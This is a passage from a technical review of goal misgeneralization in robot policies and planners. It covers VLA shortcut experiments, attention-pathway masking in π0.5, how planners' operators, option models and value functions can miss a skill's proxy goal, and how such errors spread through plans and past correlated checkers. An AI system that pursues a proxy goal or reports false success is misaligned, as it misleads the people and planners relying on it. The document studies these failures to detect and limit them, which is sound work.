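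Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second test to the swaps described earlier. They left the scene unchanged and gave the robot the training instruction for another object in it. They chose five scenes in which the original target's position, the requested object's position in training, and the requested object's current position were all different. They then recorded where the gripper first closed.

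| Model | Episodes | Place of original target | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly took the scene shortcut, and the other three mostly took the instruction shortcut. The gripper closed on the requested object first in only 2 of 1,000 episodes. All six models had learned from LIBERO demonstrations, so the same kind of data can produce either shortcut.

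The result for π0.5 seems to conflict with that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that the model usually stayed with the original target. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. The objects in this suite share only two training positions, so the original target often stands where the newly requested object stood in training. In those scenes, an instruction shortcut would look the same as staying with the original target. Zhang and colleagues excluded such scenes, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked for every object. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many of the requested objects stood at the other position in training.

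### Masking two pathways in π0.5

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether the models could still locate an object after it had moved. They measured the attention from the object's name in the instruction to the part of the image that showed the object. In π0.5 this was 6.4 times the average for the image, even after the move. In the four other models they measured, it was 0.8 to 1.5 times the average. So π0.5 seemed to have located the object, but its arm still usually went to the old place.

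Either the action expert did not use this information, or something else outweighed it. The instruction can influence π0.5's movements through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction. The experimenters masked one pathway at a time by setting its attention to zero, and repeated the test with swapped objects.

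They counted reaches more strictly here than for the earlier result of 42 out of 200. They left out reaches in two of the five tasks, because the swap had put the requested object on the suite's other training place, where a shortcut might lead the arm to it by chance. The total still includes all 200 episodes.

| Pathway masked | Reaches to the moved object | First closes at its training place |
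|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Grounding | 0 of 200 | 112 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 | 61 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 | 86 of 200 |

Masking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches, which shows that π0.5 had made some use of the object's location. Masking the direct pathway more than doubled them, which suggests that this pathway had been pulling the arm back to the familiar place. In a repeat with 250 episodes, masking the grounding pathway reduced the reaches from 35 to 0, and masking the direct pathway increased them to 71.

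In the original scenes, the arm made 199 successful reaches out of 200 with the direct pathway masked, and 213 out of 250 with the grounding pathway masked. When the object is in its usual place, either pathway can lead the arm to it.

A further experiment tested what the direct pathway carries. The experimenters requested the orange juice but let the action tokens read the instruction for a second object, while the image tokens still read the original one. The gripper closed first at the second object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes, and never did so when the action tokens read the original instruction or none. In a similar test with alphabet soup, the gripper went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes when the direct pathway carried the soup's own instruction, and in 9 when it carried another instruction or none.

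The two masks only partly separate locating an object from remembering its place. The action tokens attend to instruction tokens that have themselves attended to the image, and the image alone may also draw the arm to a familiar place. Zhang and colleagues applied the masks only to π0.5 and π0, in simulation and with one kind of arm. With the direct pathway masked in π0, the arm never reached for the moved object, and the gripper closed at the training place in 198 of 200 episodes.

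### Goal misgeneralization or memorized movement?

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a wrong grasp is goal misgeneralization only if a little tuning would make the robot follow the instruction. Otherwise, the robot may just have memorized a movement.

Good evidence supports the memorization reading. The arm in *LIBERO-PRO* closed on empty space, which does not look like competent pursuit of any object. Li concludes that VLAs tie an object's name to its place in the demonstrations and have no real understanding of objects or goals. When Zhang and colleagues moved ten objects to various new places, π0.5 reached them in 179 of 200 episodes if the move was less than 20 cm, in 16 of 143 if it was 20–30 cm, and in none of 246 if it was farther. This looks more like a stored movement with some room for adjustment than a general ability to fetch things.

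But π0.5 still used visual feedback to guide the arm towards the wrong object. When Chen and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one and then also shifted the objects, π0.5 followed the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine trials. An arm replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it.

Those nine trials were among 381 in which Chen and colleagues changed the objects' positions or the instruction and labelled what π0.5 did. In 69% it followed a familiar behaviour, either the original task, another task from training or a mixture. In 27% it did what the changed situation required, at least approximately, and in 4% its behaviour broke down. Familiar behaviour was still correct in some trials, so not all of the 69% were errors. Its behaviour rarely broke down, so a general loss of competence is an unlikely explanation for the errors.

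The masking experiment is the best evidence that π0.5 also retains the ability to reach the right object. Masking the direct pathway raised task success with swapped objects from 15 to 81 of 200 episodes, including the two tasks left out of the stricter measure of reaches. Masking is not the "little tuning" that the definition mentions, but it adds no training and no information about where the object is, so the network must already have contained any ability the arm showed afterwards. Pathway-separated guidance, a repair that Zhang and colleagues built from the two masks, draws out more of this ability.

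Li found a different retained ability in π0. After learning to put cream cheese in a bowl and a bowl on a cabinet, the robot failed to put cream cheese on the cabinet. Li recorded the network's internal states during demonstrations of two such tasks and blended them into a new attempt, shifting gradually from the first task to the second. Across 20 recombined tasks, success rose from 9% to 83%. π0 had therefore learned the necessary parts of the tasks but couldn't combine them by itself. However, every pick-up and put-down location had appeared in its training, so a robot that had only memorized object locations could also pass this test. The test doesn't show that π0 can find an object that has moved, and the masks gave no clear evidence that it can.

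Even within π0.5, the explanation for the failure varies by object. For the soup and the butter, the name picked out the moved object in the image, and strengthening the grounding pathway or weakening the direct one improved the arm's reaches. These failures are good candidates for goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition. For the barbecue sauce, the name barely distinguished the right bottle, and neither change helped after a swap. The arm's mistake looks the same from outside, but here it may be a failure to recognize the object.

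These experiments don't settle the question for the three models that followed the scene, because high scores in the original scenes don't show that a model can find the requested object elsewhere. A direct test would be to train each model a little more with moved objects, then check whether it soon fetches moved objects that were not in the new training. More of the wrong grasps could count under Langosco and colleagues' definition, which does not require the ability to find the object elsewhere.

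## What the planner believes a skill will do

No planner commanded the robots in these experiments. A planner chooses a command before it can observe the result, so it needs a prediction of what the command will do. This section calls that prediction a "belief", whether it is an entry in a list of actions, the output of a network or a single number. A belief usually comes from one of three sources: a description of what the skill is for, a model fitted to the skill's past runs, or an estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed. All three can fail to show that a skill is pursuing a proxy.

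### Declared effects

In classical planning, programmers describe each action with a symbolic operator. The operator lists the facts that must hold before the action (its preconditions), the facts that the action makes true (its added effects) and the facts that it makes false (its removed effects). Given the current state s, which is a set of true facts, and an action A, the planner computes the next state by a rule that Quartey writes as

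Γ(s, A) = (s \ Del(A)) ∪ Add(A)

The rule deletes the facts an action removes, inserts the facts it adds, and leaves all other facts unchanged. An operator for "pick up the oil bottle" might require an empty hand, add "oil in hand" and remove "hand empty". The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, where each action's preconditions hold just before it is applied.

This calculation does not include the policy that moves the arm. A policy that takes whichever bottle is on the left gets the same operator as one that looks for oil, so the planner predicts the same result for both. Planners built on language models often have even less information. They may choose among phrases such as "pick up the cup", with no stated preconditions or effects, so the language model has to fill these in from its general knowledge of what the words mean.

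A hand-written operator describes a skill's intended effect, and the planner treats this as the effect the skill actually has. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) points out that a person can specify what a skill should achieve, but the true conditions depend on what the robot can do.

One way to narrow this gap is to check the declaration when the skill stops. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Craftax, a survival game where an agent gathers materials, makes tools and mines diamonds. A language model reads the game's manual and proposes operators. The one for making an iron pickaxe requires a crafting table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and some wood, iron and coal. It adds an iron pickaxe and removes one unit of each material. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each operator. A short program, also written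 by the language model, tests whether the skill has finished, for instance by checking the inventory for the new pickaxe.

The program checks only the effects a skill adds. The effects it removes are assumed, because the skill's own reward doesn't limit how much the skill uses up. A skill could therefore make the pickaxe, pass the check and leave less wood than the next step needs. Zabounidis and colleagues reduce this risk by training skills in sequence and counting the rewards of later skills towards earlier ones. A skill that wastes wood, or that collects iron but leaves the agent weak and next to an enemy, then loses reward when a later skill fails.

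In the kitchen example, a check for "oil in hand" would immediately catch a skill that fetched vinegar instead, if the program could tell the bottles apart. If the program's vocabulary had only "bottle in hand", that skill would pass. A skill that fetched the oil but knocked over the salt on the way would pass either check.

### Correcting a declaration

SCALAR can also revise its operators. Once a policy has begun to succeed, the language model compares the operator with ten successful runs and corrects the preconditions and effects. The comparison covers each whole run because a policy can pick up a missing ingredient along the way. If a pickaxe takes three pieces of iron but the planner has supplied only two, the agent will succeed only when it happens to find a third nearby. A record of only the start and end of such a run would suggest that two were enough.

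Zabounidis and colleagues tested the value of these revisions by changing the game's recipes. The results below are the percentage of attempts in which the agent collected a diamond. The second column is for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with no operators.

| Change to the game | Ordinary agent | SCALAR, operators not revised | SCALAR, operators revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
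| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Crafting table needs 3 wood | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |
| Iron sword needs 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

The crafting table result is the most informative. The ordinary agent did almost as well as before, so the extra wood was not a serious obstacle in itself. SCALAR almost never succeeded until it revised its operators, which suggests that the false declaration caused most of its failures. The sword made no difference to SCALAR because a diamond doesn't require one. These tests changed the game's rules but not the skills' goals, so they measure how much a false operator hurts performance, not how often a proxy produces one.

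The same method would be less effective when a skill has learned a proxy goal. It learns mainly from successful runs, and if the oil stood on the left in all ten, those runs would fit "takes the oil" and "takes what is on the left" equally well. The revised operator must also use a fixed vocabulary. Zabounidis and colleagues say that their method corrects quantities, such as the amount of wood, within a fixed structure. If the vocabulary has no term for which side a bottle is on, no revision could describe a skill that takes what is on the left.

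Other systems derive the operators themselves from demonstrations. Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, start with a given vocabulary and 100 to 250 demonstrations. Their system cuts the demonstrations into segments and groups those that changed the same facts. The changed facts become the operator's effects. The preconditions P are the facts that held at the start of every segment γ in the group:

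P = ⋂ s(γ)

The system then trains the policy on the same segments. Silver and colleagues call the relation between the operator and the policy a "contract", under which the policy should produce the operator's effects wherever the operator's preconditions hold. The demonstrations satisfy the contract automatically because the system derived the operator from them.

If the oil was left of the stove in every demonstration, this rule alone should make "the oil is left of the stove" a precondition and keep the planner from calling the skill in the rearranged kitchen. But the system also discards facts that involve any object the skill doesn't change. Lifting the oil changes facts about the hand and the bottle and none about the stove, so the system drops that precondition. This lets a skill apply in new scenes, but here it would remove the one fact that confined the skill to the kitchen where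 it works.

Silver and colleagues' planner has another safeguard. Before acting, it runs the policies in an exact simulator of its environment and checks that each produces its declared effects. If the vocabulary distinguished oil from vinegar, that check would reveal the mistake before the arm moved.

### Option models learned from the skill's own runs

A planner can also learn an option model from records of what the skill has done. Each record gives the state in which the skill started, the state in which it stopped, the time it took and the reward it collected. The fitted model predicts the last three for a new starting state. Such a model may predict that a skill often drops the bottle, or that it takes twice as long in a crowded kitchen, even if nobody declared either.

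Kroemer and colleagues describe two ways to learn from such records. In one, the robot runs a skill from many states and labels each state by whether the desired outcome followed. In the other, it groups the outcomes, which can uncover effects that nobody specified, such as a box toppling when pushed. Grouping could reveal that the oil-fetching skill sometimes ends with vinegar in the gripper, but only if at least one recorded run ended that way.

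The two features of a bottle that matter here are its contents and its position. Suppose all 1,000 recorded runs come from the training kitchen.

| Bottle on the left | Bottle on the right | Result if the skill seeks oil | Result if it seeks the left bottle | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Vinegar | Oil | Oil | 1,000 |
| Vinegar | Oil | Oil | Vinegar | 0 |

The two explanations agree about every run on record, so the model has to fill in the second row without evidence. Bayes' rule makes this exact. After a series of runs, the odds that the skill seeks oil and not the left bottle are

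odds after = odds before × ∏ᵢ [ P(resultᵢ | seeks oil) / P(resultᵢ | seeks left) ]

In the training kitchen, every factor in the product is 1, so even a million runs leave the odds unchanged. More data of this kind can only make the model more precise about the first row.

A few runs in the rearranged kitchen would be enough to change this. Suppose a skill of either kind gets the bottle it seeks 95% of the time and otherwise takes the other one. Each run that ends with vinegar then multiplies the odds that the skill seeks oil by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If those odds started at 99 to 1, three such runs would make it about 98.6% probable that the skill seeks the left bottle.

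The skill would be the same after these runs, but the planner could now work around it. It could use another skill to put the oil on the left first, or call "pick up the oil bottle" when it needed the vinegar. A skill with the wrong goal is still useful if the planner can accurately predict where it will end.

The correction works only if the model's predictions depend on the layout. If the model recorded only an overall success rate, three failures after 950 successes in 1,000 runs would lower its estimate only from 95% to 94.7%. Even a neural network that receives the layout as an input may learn little from three unusual examples among a thousand, for the same reason that a handful of moved coins may not change a policy.

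Langosco and colleagues relate this kind of ambiguity to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Some ambiguities there are permanent. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so an observer can never learn the rewards' scale. Others are "experimental" because the agent has not yet faced a situation in which its possible goals would lead to different behaviour. The ambiguity between the oil and the left bottle is experimental, so new runs can resolve it.

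The same gap in the training data can thus affect both the skill and its model. Training never required the skill to distinguish oil from the left-hand position, and the resulting runs give the model no evidence about which one the skill pursues. Testing the model on unseen runs from the same kitchen won't reveal the problem, because its predictions will be right whenever the oil is on the left.

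### A skill that predicts its own effects

A skill and the planner's model of it are most closely linked when one network produces both. Quartey's Predicate-Action Skills (PACTS) generate a short sequence of movements and predict which facts will be true as the robot carries them out. The network learns to do both from the same demonstrations, in which people or a simulator label the relevant facts. The planner takes the current state from these predictions when it decides whether a skill has finished and which one to run next.

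The forecasts can be very accurate. In a simulated task with blocks to push and a barrier to open, the best version scored 0.989 on a measure where 1 means no missed facts and no false ones. A separately trained predictor scored 0.948. In another test, a perturbation closed the barrier after the robot had opened it. Because each forecast starts from a fresh observation, the next ones reflected the change. The planner then had the robot reopen the barrier before continuing.

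This test shows that the forecasts can follow unexpected events and don't just repeat the plan. But the demonstrations had shown the barrier both closed and open, which gave the network a reason to learn the difference. If the oil bottle were always on the left in the demonstrations, the network would have no such reason to learn to tell oil from vinegar. It might then reach for the left bottle and forecast "oil in hand" as the gripper closed on vinegar.

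That last step is an inference, since Quartey did not test a skill with a proxy goal. Quartey does warn that the forecasts are predictions, not independent measurements of success, and that the skills can fail when conditions differ from those in training. The distinction matters when interpreting PACTS's coherence tests, which measured how well the forecast facts agreed with the facts its movements produced. On familiar tasks, one would expect high coherence both from a skill that seeks oil and from one that seeks the left bottle.

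### Value functions as feasibility scores

Some planners use only an estimate of whether a skill will succeed. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early example, SayCan. A language model can propose sensible steps for a task without any information about what the robot can currently do. SayCan supplies that information with a value function, a network that estimates future reward from the current camera image and the skill's description.

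For an instruction i, a state s and a skill with description ℓ, SayCan multiplies two numbers:

score = p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

The first is the language model's estimate that the skill is a useful next step. The second comes from the value function. During training, a skill received a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if at least two of three human raters judged that it had succeeded, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of success. SayCan runs the skill with the highest score, adds its description to the list of steps, and repeats the calculation.

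In an example with invented numbers, "pick up the oil bottle" gets 0.6 from the language model and 0.9 from the value function in the rearranged kitchen, for a score of 0.54. "Go to the other counter" gets 0.2 and 0.95, for a score of 0.19, so the robot reaches for the oil. If the value function had given the true chance of getting the oil, say 0.05, that skill would have scored 0.03 and the robot would have gone to the other counter. The formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so it cannot represent a skill that makes matters worse.

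Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, compared with 67% when it used the language score without the feasibility scores. Of the errors, 65% came from the language model and 35% from the value functions. The robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and completed 60%.

Raters judged a plan by its list of skills, whether or not the robot carried them out successfully, so the error split doesn't measure how often a skill pursued the wrong goal. A plan could count as correct even if the arm took the wrong can when told to pick up a cola. Such mistakes would widen the gap between the planning and completion rates, which was 10 percentage points in the mock kitchen and 21 in the real one, but so would dropped objects and missed grasps.

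The score could also describe one policy's chance of success when a different policy moved the arm. Ahn and colleagues found that policies trained by imitation succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, but they took the value functions from reinforcement learning whichever kind of policy they used.

### What the CoinRun critic valued

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent shows that a value function and a policy can diverge even when they learn together. The agent's policy, or actor, chose its movements, while its value function, or critic, estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they mapped which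 parts of an image affected the estimate, the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

The actor always ran on past the permeable end wall. If it had pursued what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the actor kept going. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

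The same training had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin. This caused no trouble during training, when moving right led to the wall and the coin lay beside it. But if a planner used the critic to decide when to call a "fetch the coin" skill, the critic would give a high score near the end wall even if the coin was elsewhere. The planner would then call the skill, which would run past the wall.

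A robot's feasibility score could plausibly fail in the same way. If training never separated the proxy from the intended outcome, the score may be high when only the proxy is within reach, such as when vinegar stands in the oil's usual place and the oil is out of reach. This is an inference from a video game, and SayCan's value functions had some advantages over the CoinRun critic. They learned about many objects, and their training included failed attempts with a reward of 0. Ahn and colleagues also show that the scores for picking things up were high when a can and an apple were in view and low when the robot was crossing an empty space. But the empty space contained neither the right object nor a wrong one that fit a proxy, so this comparison doesn't test whether the scores depended on a proxy.

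### Trusting a false prediction and searching for one

In all of these cases, the planner can go wrong just by relying on its prediction of what a skill will do. It calls "pick up the oil bottle" because frying an egg requires oil, and it would do so even if this were the only plan available. The prediction happens to be false in this kitchen, but the planner did not seek out the error.

Comparing many plans can also lead a planner to overrate the one it chooses. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but the estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 2.5 on average, because the comparison favours plans whose value was overestimated. With ten plans the figure is about 1.5, and with one plan it is 0. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely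 it is to choose one mainly because of an error in the model.

Silver and colleagues' planner keeps trying new subgoals until a simulated run succeeds. This finds plans that work when the simulator is exact, but with a learned simulator, the search could stop at a plan that succeeds only because of an error in the simulation.

SayCan can have both problems. It picks the skill with the highest score, so it will tend to favour skills whose chances of success it overestimates. It will also rely on a wrong score for a skill that the task plainly requires. Considering fewer skills would reduce the first problem but would not help with the oil, because the planner would still make the same false prediction about the one skill it needs.

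## How the error travels through a plan

Suppose a household robot must bring someone the oil. Its plan calls three skills: fetch the oil bottle, put it on a tray, and deliver the tray. The numbers here are invented. Each skill works mechanically 95% of the time, meaning it grips, places or carries whatever it goes for. In 20% of homes, someone has swapped the oil and the vinegar. The fetching skill identifies the bottle by its location, so in those homes it picks up the vinegar.

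The planner's model doesn't allow for swaps. It multiplies the three success rates and predicts that the oil will arrive 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time.

| | Oil delivered | Vinegar delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's prediction | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Homes with the usual layout | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Homes with swapped bottles | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| All homes | 68.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |

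Multiplying the steps' estimated chances of success is a sensible way to score a plan in which every step has to work. *STAP* (2022), a method for putting robot skills in sequence, does this because a sum can be high even when one step is bound to fail. If nine skills always work and one never does, their success probabilities add up to 9, the same as for ten skills that each work 90% of the time, but the products are 0 and about 0.35.

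The planner's 85.7% is correct in one sense. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017) defines a successful plan as one that can run to completion, whatever reward it earns. Each skill must end in a state from which the next can start. Vinegar doesn't prevent this, because the tray skill can start with it in the gripper and the delivery skill can start with it on the tray. If the last skill must also finish its movement, 85.7% of plans succeed by this standard, though a fifth of those deliver the wrong bottle.

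Meanwhile, the planner's record of the world becomes less accurate. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) explains how a planner can use one operator for many objects by filling in a name, so that "open door X" becomes "open door B". In the same way, "pick up X" becomes "pick up the oil". From then on, the planner copies the name into each prediction and keeps the old value of any fact that a skill isn't supposed to change.

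| After this skill | Planner's record | Facts in a swapped home |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Oil in hand, vinegar on the shelf | Vinegar in hand, oil on the shelf |
| Put on tray | Oil on the tray, vinegar on the shelf | Vinegar on the tray, oil on the shelf |
| Deliver | Oil delivered, vinegar on the shelf | Vinegar delivered, oil on the shelf |

Only the fetching skill went wrong, but every later entry about the bottles is false. If the next task needs vinegar, the planner will send the robot to a shelf that no longer has any.

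### Why trying again doesn't help

Robots often repeat a step that fails. If a grasp works half the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Repetition doesn't help in a home with swapped bottles, because when the robot puts the vinegar back and calls the skill again, the arm returns to the same place and picks up the same bottle.

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) illustrates this distinction with a robot whose gripper may have an internal fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. Nobody will know until the robot tries, but the gripper already either has the fault or doesn't, so repeated attempts on a heavy ball will either all succeed or all fail. If the chance of a fault is one half, the chance of success after three attempts is still 50%.

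They measure a plan's robustness by adding up the probabilities of all the models of the world in which it works:

R(plan) = Σ Pr(model), over the models in which the plan reaches the goal

In their worked example, an action has a 90% chance of depending on a condition that doesn't hold, so it would reach the goal with probability 0.1, even if repeated. The plan follows it with a different action that has a 50% chance of producing the same result, which raises robustness to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A different way of getting the oil could help in the same way, as long as it didn't also rely on location.

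The kind of failure a robot has is not always obvious. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) estimates the reliability of a smoothie-making robot that may attempt each step three times. Its best skill for putting a strawberry in the blender worked in 3 of 10 trials, so the formula for independent attempts gives a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of success within three tries. With the other steps included, the estimate for the whole task is about 34%, or 6% if the recipe needs six strawberries.

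However, 3 successes in 10 could mean that every attempt has a 30% chance, or that the robot can always grasp some strawberries and never the rest. In the second case, the robot would still grasp only 30% of the strawberries even with three attempts at each. The paper attributes the failures mainly to variation in the fruit's shape and position, so attempts on the same strawberry may well be less independent than the formula assumes.

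### What a check can catch

Suppose the robot checks the result after fetching. A check for "holding something" detects an empty gripper but passes the vinegar. An identity check that catches 90% of wrong bottles cuts vinegar deliveries from 17.1% to 1.7%. When it catches a wrong bottle, though, the robot still doesn't have the oil, so it delivers nothing.

Combining an imperfect check with repeated calls has an awkward side effect. The table is based on the assumptions that the checks never reject the oil, that the identity check's mistakes are independent, and that the robot puts any rejected bottle back where it found it.

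| Check and number of fetching attempts | Oil delivered | Vinegar delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, one attempt | 68.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| "Holding something", up to three | 72.2% | 18.0% | 9.8% |
| Identity, one attempt | 68.6% | 1.7% | 29.7% |
| Identity, up to three | 72.2% | 4.7% | 23.1% |

Retrying corrects missed grasps, so oil deliveries rise a little. But in a swapped home, every new attempt brings the vinegar again, and the identity check may fail to catch it. Retrying with this check therefore nearly triples the number of wrong deliveries.

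A check that wrongly reports success can do more harm than one that wrongly reports failure. According to *From Dialogue to Execution*, a false report of failure uses up at most the remaining attempts, whereas a false report of success lets the plan continue without a condition it needs, and nothing limits the damage. The paper therefore recommends reporting failure when in doubt. *MobiAgent* (2026) lists false reports of success among the causes of later failures in its own robot system.

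A 90% catch rate in testing may not hold in the homes where the check is needed. If the check learned from the same images as the skill, it may share the skill's proxy, and then it would catch none of the swaps. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports this kind of dependence between language-model agents, in an evaluation of 18,000 missions where one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. These agents were not robot skills, so the 90% figure doesn't carry over, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a checker's mistakes are independent of the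 mistakes it is meant to catch.

### When the error passes on, stalls the plan or cancels out

An error carries over to the next skill when the wrong result still meets that skill's starting conditions. For example, if a robot picks up vinegar instead of oil, a skill that puts any bottle on a tray can still start. Such a skill is more useful than one that accepts only oil, but it also lets more errors through.

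Training can encourage this. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a method called skill chaining, which works backwards from the task's goal. Each new skill is trained to reach states from which the next skill is likely to succeed. If the tray skill works with any bottle, a fetching skill trained only to reach the tray skill's starting states is not rewarded for telling bottles apart.

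Whether the error then lasts depends on what the later skills change. Andersen and Konidaris describe skills that set some features of the world and leave the rest alone. Walking to the kitchen changes where you are, but not how much petrol is in your car. Putting a bottle on a tray and delivering the tray change the bottle's location, but not its contents. So the contents are still wrong at the end of the plan, while a mistake about where the gripper held the bottle might disappear once the bottle is standing on the tray.

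The plan stalls when the next skill can't start from the wrong result. If the tray had a square slot that fitted only the oil bottle, every vinegar delivery would become a case in which nothing arrives, as if the slot were a perfect identity check. But the failure would occur at the tray, so a planner that blamed the most recent skill would replace or retrain the wrong one.

For the plan to stall, something must also detect the problem. Quartey distinguishes a skill's symbolic precondition from the physical states in which the skill can run. If the planner checks only its own record, an entry of "oil in hand" satisfies the precondition even when the hand is empty. The skill may not detect the problem either. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that missed a bowl and kept moving its empty gripper towards the plate. *STAP* warns of a related problem during planning, when a success estimate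 can be falsely high in a state unlike those the skill was trained on.

Sometimes the error does no harm because nothing later depends on it, for example if the person only wanted a bottle to prop open a window. Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose the plan is to put both the oil and the vinegar on a tray, and both fetching skills choose a bottle by its place. In a home where the two bottles are swapped, the call for oil brings vinegar and the call for vinegar brings oil, so the tray still ends up as planned. This works only because the order doesn't matter. If the robot had to pour the oil into a pan before fetching the vinegar, the same two errors would put vinegar in the pan and ruin the dish.

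### Five calls with separate causes or a shared one

Longer plans call more skills, and the effect on the plan depends on whether the skills' errors have a common cause. Suppose a plan makes five calls, each with a 20% chance of producing the wrong result, and ignore mechanical failures and errors that cancel out. If the causes are independent, perhaps because each skill relies on a different proxy, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If instead all five skills rely on location, and one in five kitchens is a mirror image of the training kitchen, 80% of plans are unaffected and the rest go wrong at every call.

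| Wrong calls in the plan | Independent causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 80% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0% |
| 3 or 4 | 5.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20% |

Both columns average one wrong call per plan. Even so, a tester who ran one plan in each of ten randomly chosen homes would almost certainly see an error if the causes were independent, but would have about an 11% chance of seeing none if the cause were shared. A shared cause is easier to deal with once found, though, because one wrong grasp reveals the problem behind all five.

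Published reliability estimates often assume that steps fail independently. On that assumption, *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes software for automating clinical workflows, calculates that if each call to an outside system succeeds 97.08% of the time, five calls will all succeed about 86% of the time and ten calls about 74%. It warns that real rates could be worse or better, because failures often share a cause and staff or retries can repair some of them.

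Without any assumption about dependence, the success rates of the single calls say remarkably little about the plan. The chance that m calls all succeed can be no higher than the success rate p of the weakest, and no lower than

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

For five calls at 80%, this gives a range from 0% to 80%. The best case is 80%, when the errors share one cause. The worst is 0%, when exactly one call goes wrong in every home, so every plan is affected. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the guaranteed minimum is zero whenever the average success rate is below 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of calls. Here the rate is exactly at that threshold. They narrow the range by measuring how often components succeed together.

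*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) has a simple model for cases in between. With probability ρ all the agents share one outcome, and otherwise they err independently. Applied to the five calls, this gives

P(no wrong calls) = ρ × 0.8 + (1 − ρ) × 0.8⁵

With ρ = 0.5, about 56% of plans would be unaffected. A higher ρ raises this share because the plan needs every call to work. But it makes retries and backups less useful, since they need only one success and a higher ρ makes it more likely that all of them fail together. If five attempts at the same thing each fail 20% of the time, all five fail in about 0.03% of cases when the failures are independent and in 20% when they share a cause.

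### A bound on the lost value

The examples so far used known probabilities. Reinforcement-learning theory asks a more general question: if a planner's option models are wrong by a limited amount, how wrong can its estimate of a plan's value be? For this purpose, it helps to separate the two parts of an option model that the earlier formula combined. Let P be the ordinary probability of each end state and g(s, o) the expected discount over the skill's duration. The value of calling skill o in state s, and then continuing according to some fixed policy for choosing skills, is

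Q(s, o) = r(s, o) + g(s, o) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′)

The planner computes the same thing with its own predictions, r̂, P̂ and V̂. Let e_R be its largest error in predicting a skill's reward, and e_P its largest error in predicting the end state, measured as total variation distance. Let g be the largest expected discount of any skill, and let all values lie between 0 and V_max. Then the error in Q is at most

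e_R + g |Σ (P − P̂) V| + g Σ P̂ |V − V̂|

The middle term covers the mistake about where this skill ends. At worst, the model puts probability e_P on the best possible state when it belongs on the worst, which costs e_P · V_max. The last term covers mistakes about everything that happens afterwards. If Δ is the largest value error anywhere, that term is at most gΔ, so

Δ ≤ e_R + g · e_P · V_max + gΔ

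and therefore

Δ ≤ (e_R + g · e_P · V_max) / (1 − g)

The version for single actions is called the simulation lemma. Longer skills have a smaller g, which tightens the bound because the plan calls fewer skills before discounting makes the future unimportant.

The derivation assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen skill. It also assumes that the model predicts each skill's expected discount correctly and that a skill's duration and end state are independent. If the model can also be wrong about duration, e_P has to measure the error in the end state and duration together, and the g in the numerator becomes the one-step discount γ. Both e_R and e_P are the largest errors over all states and skills.

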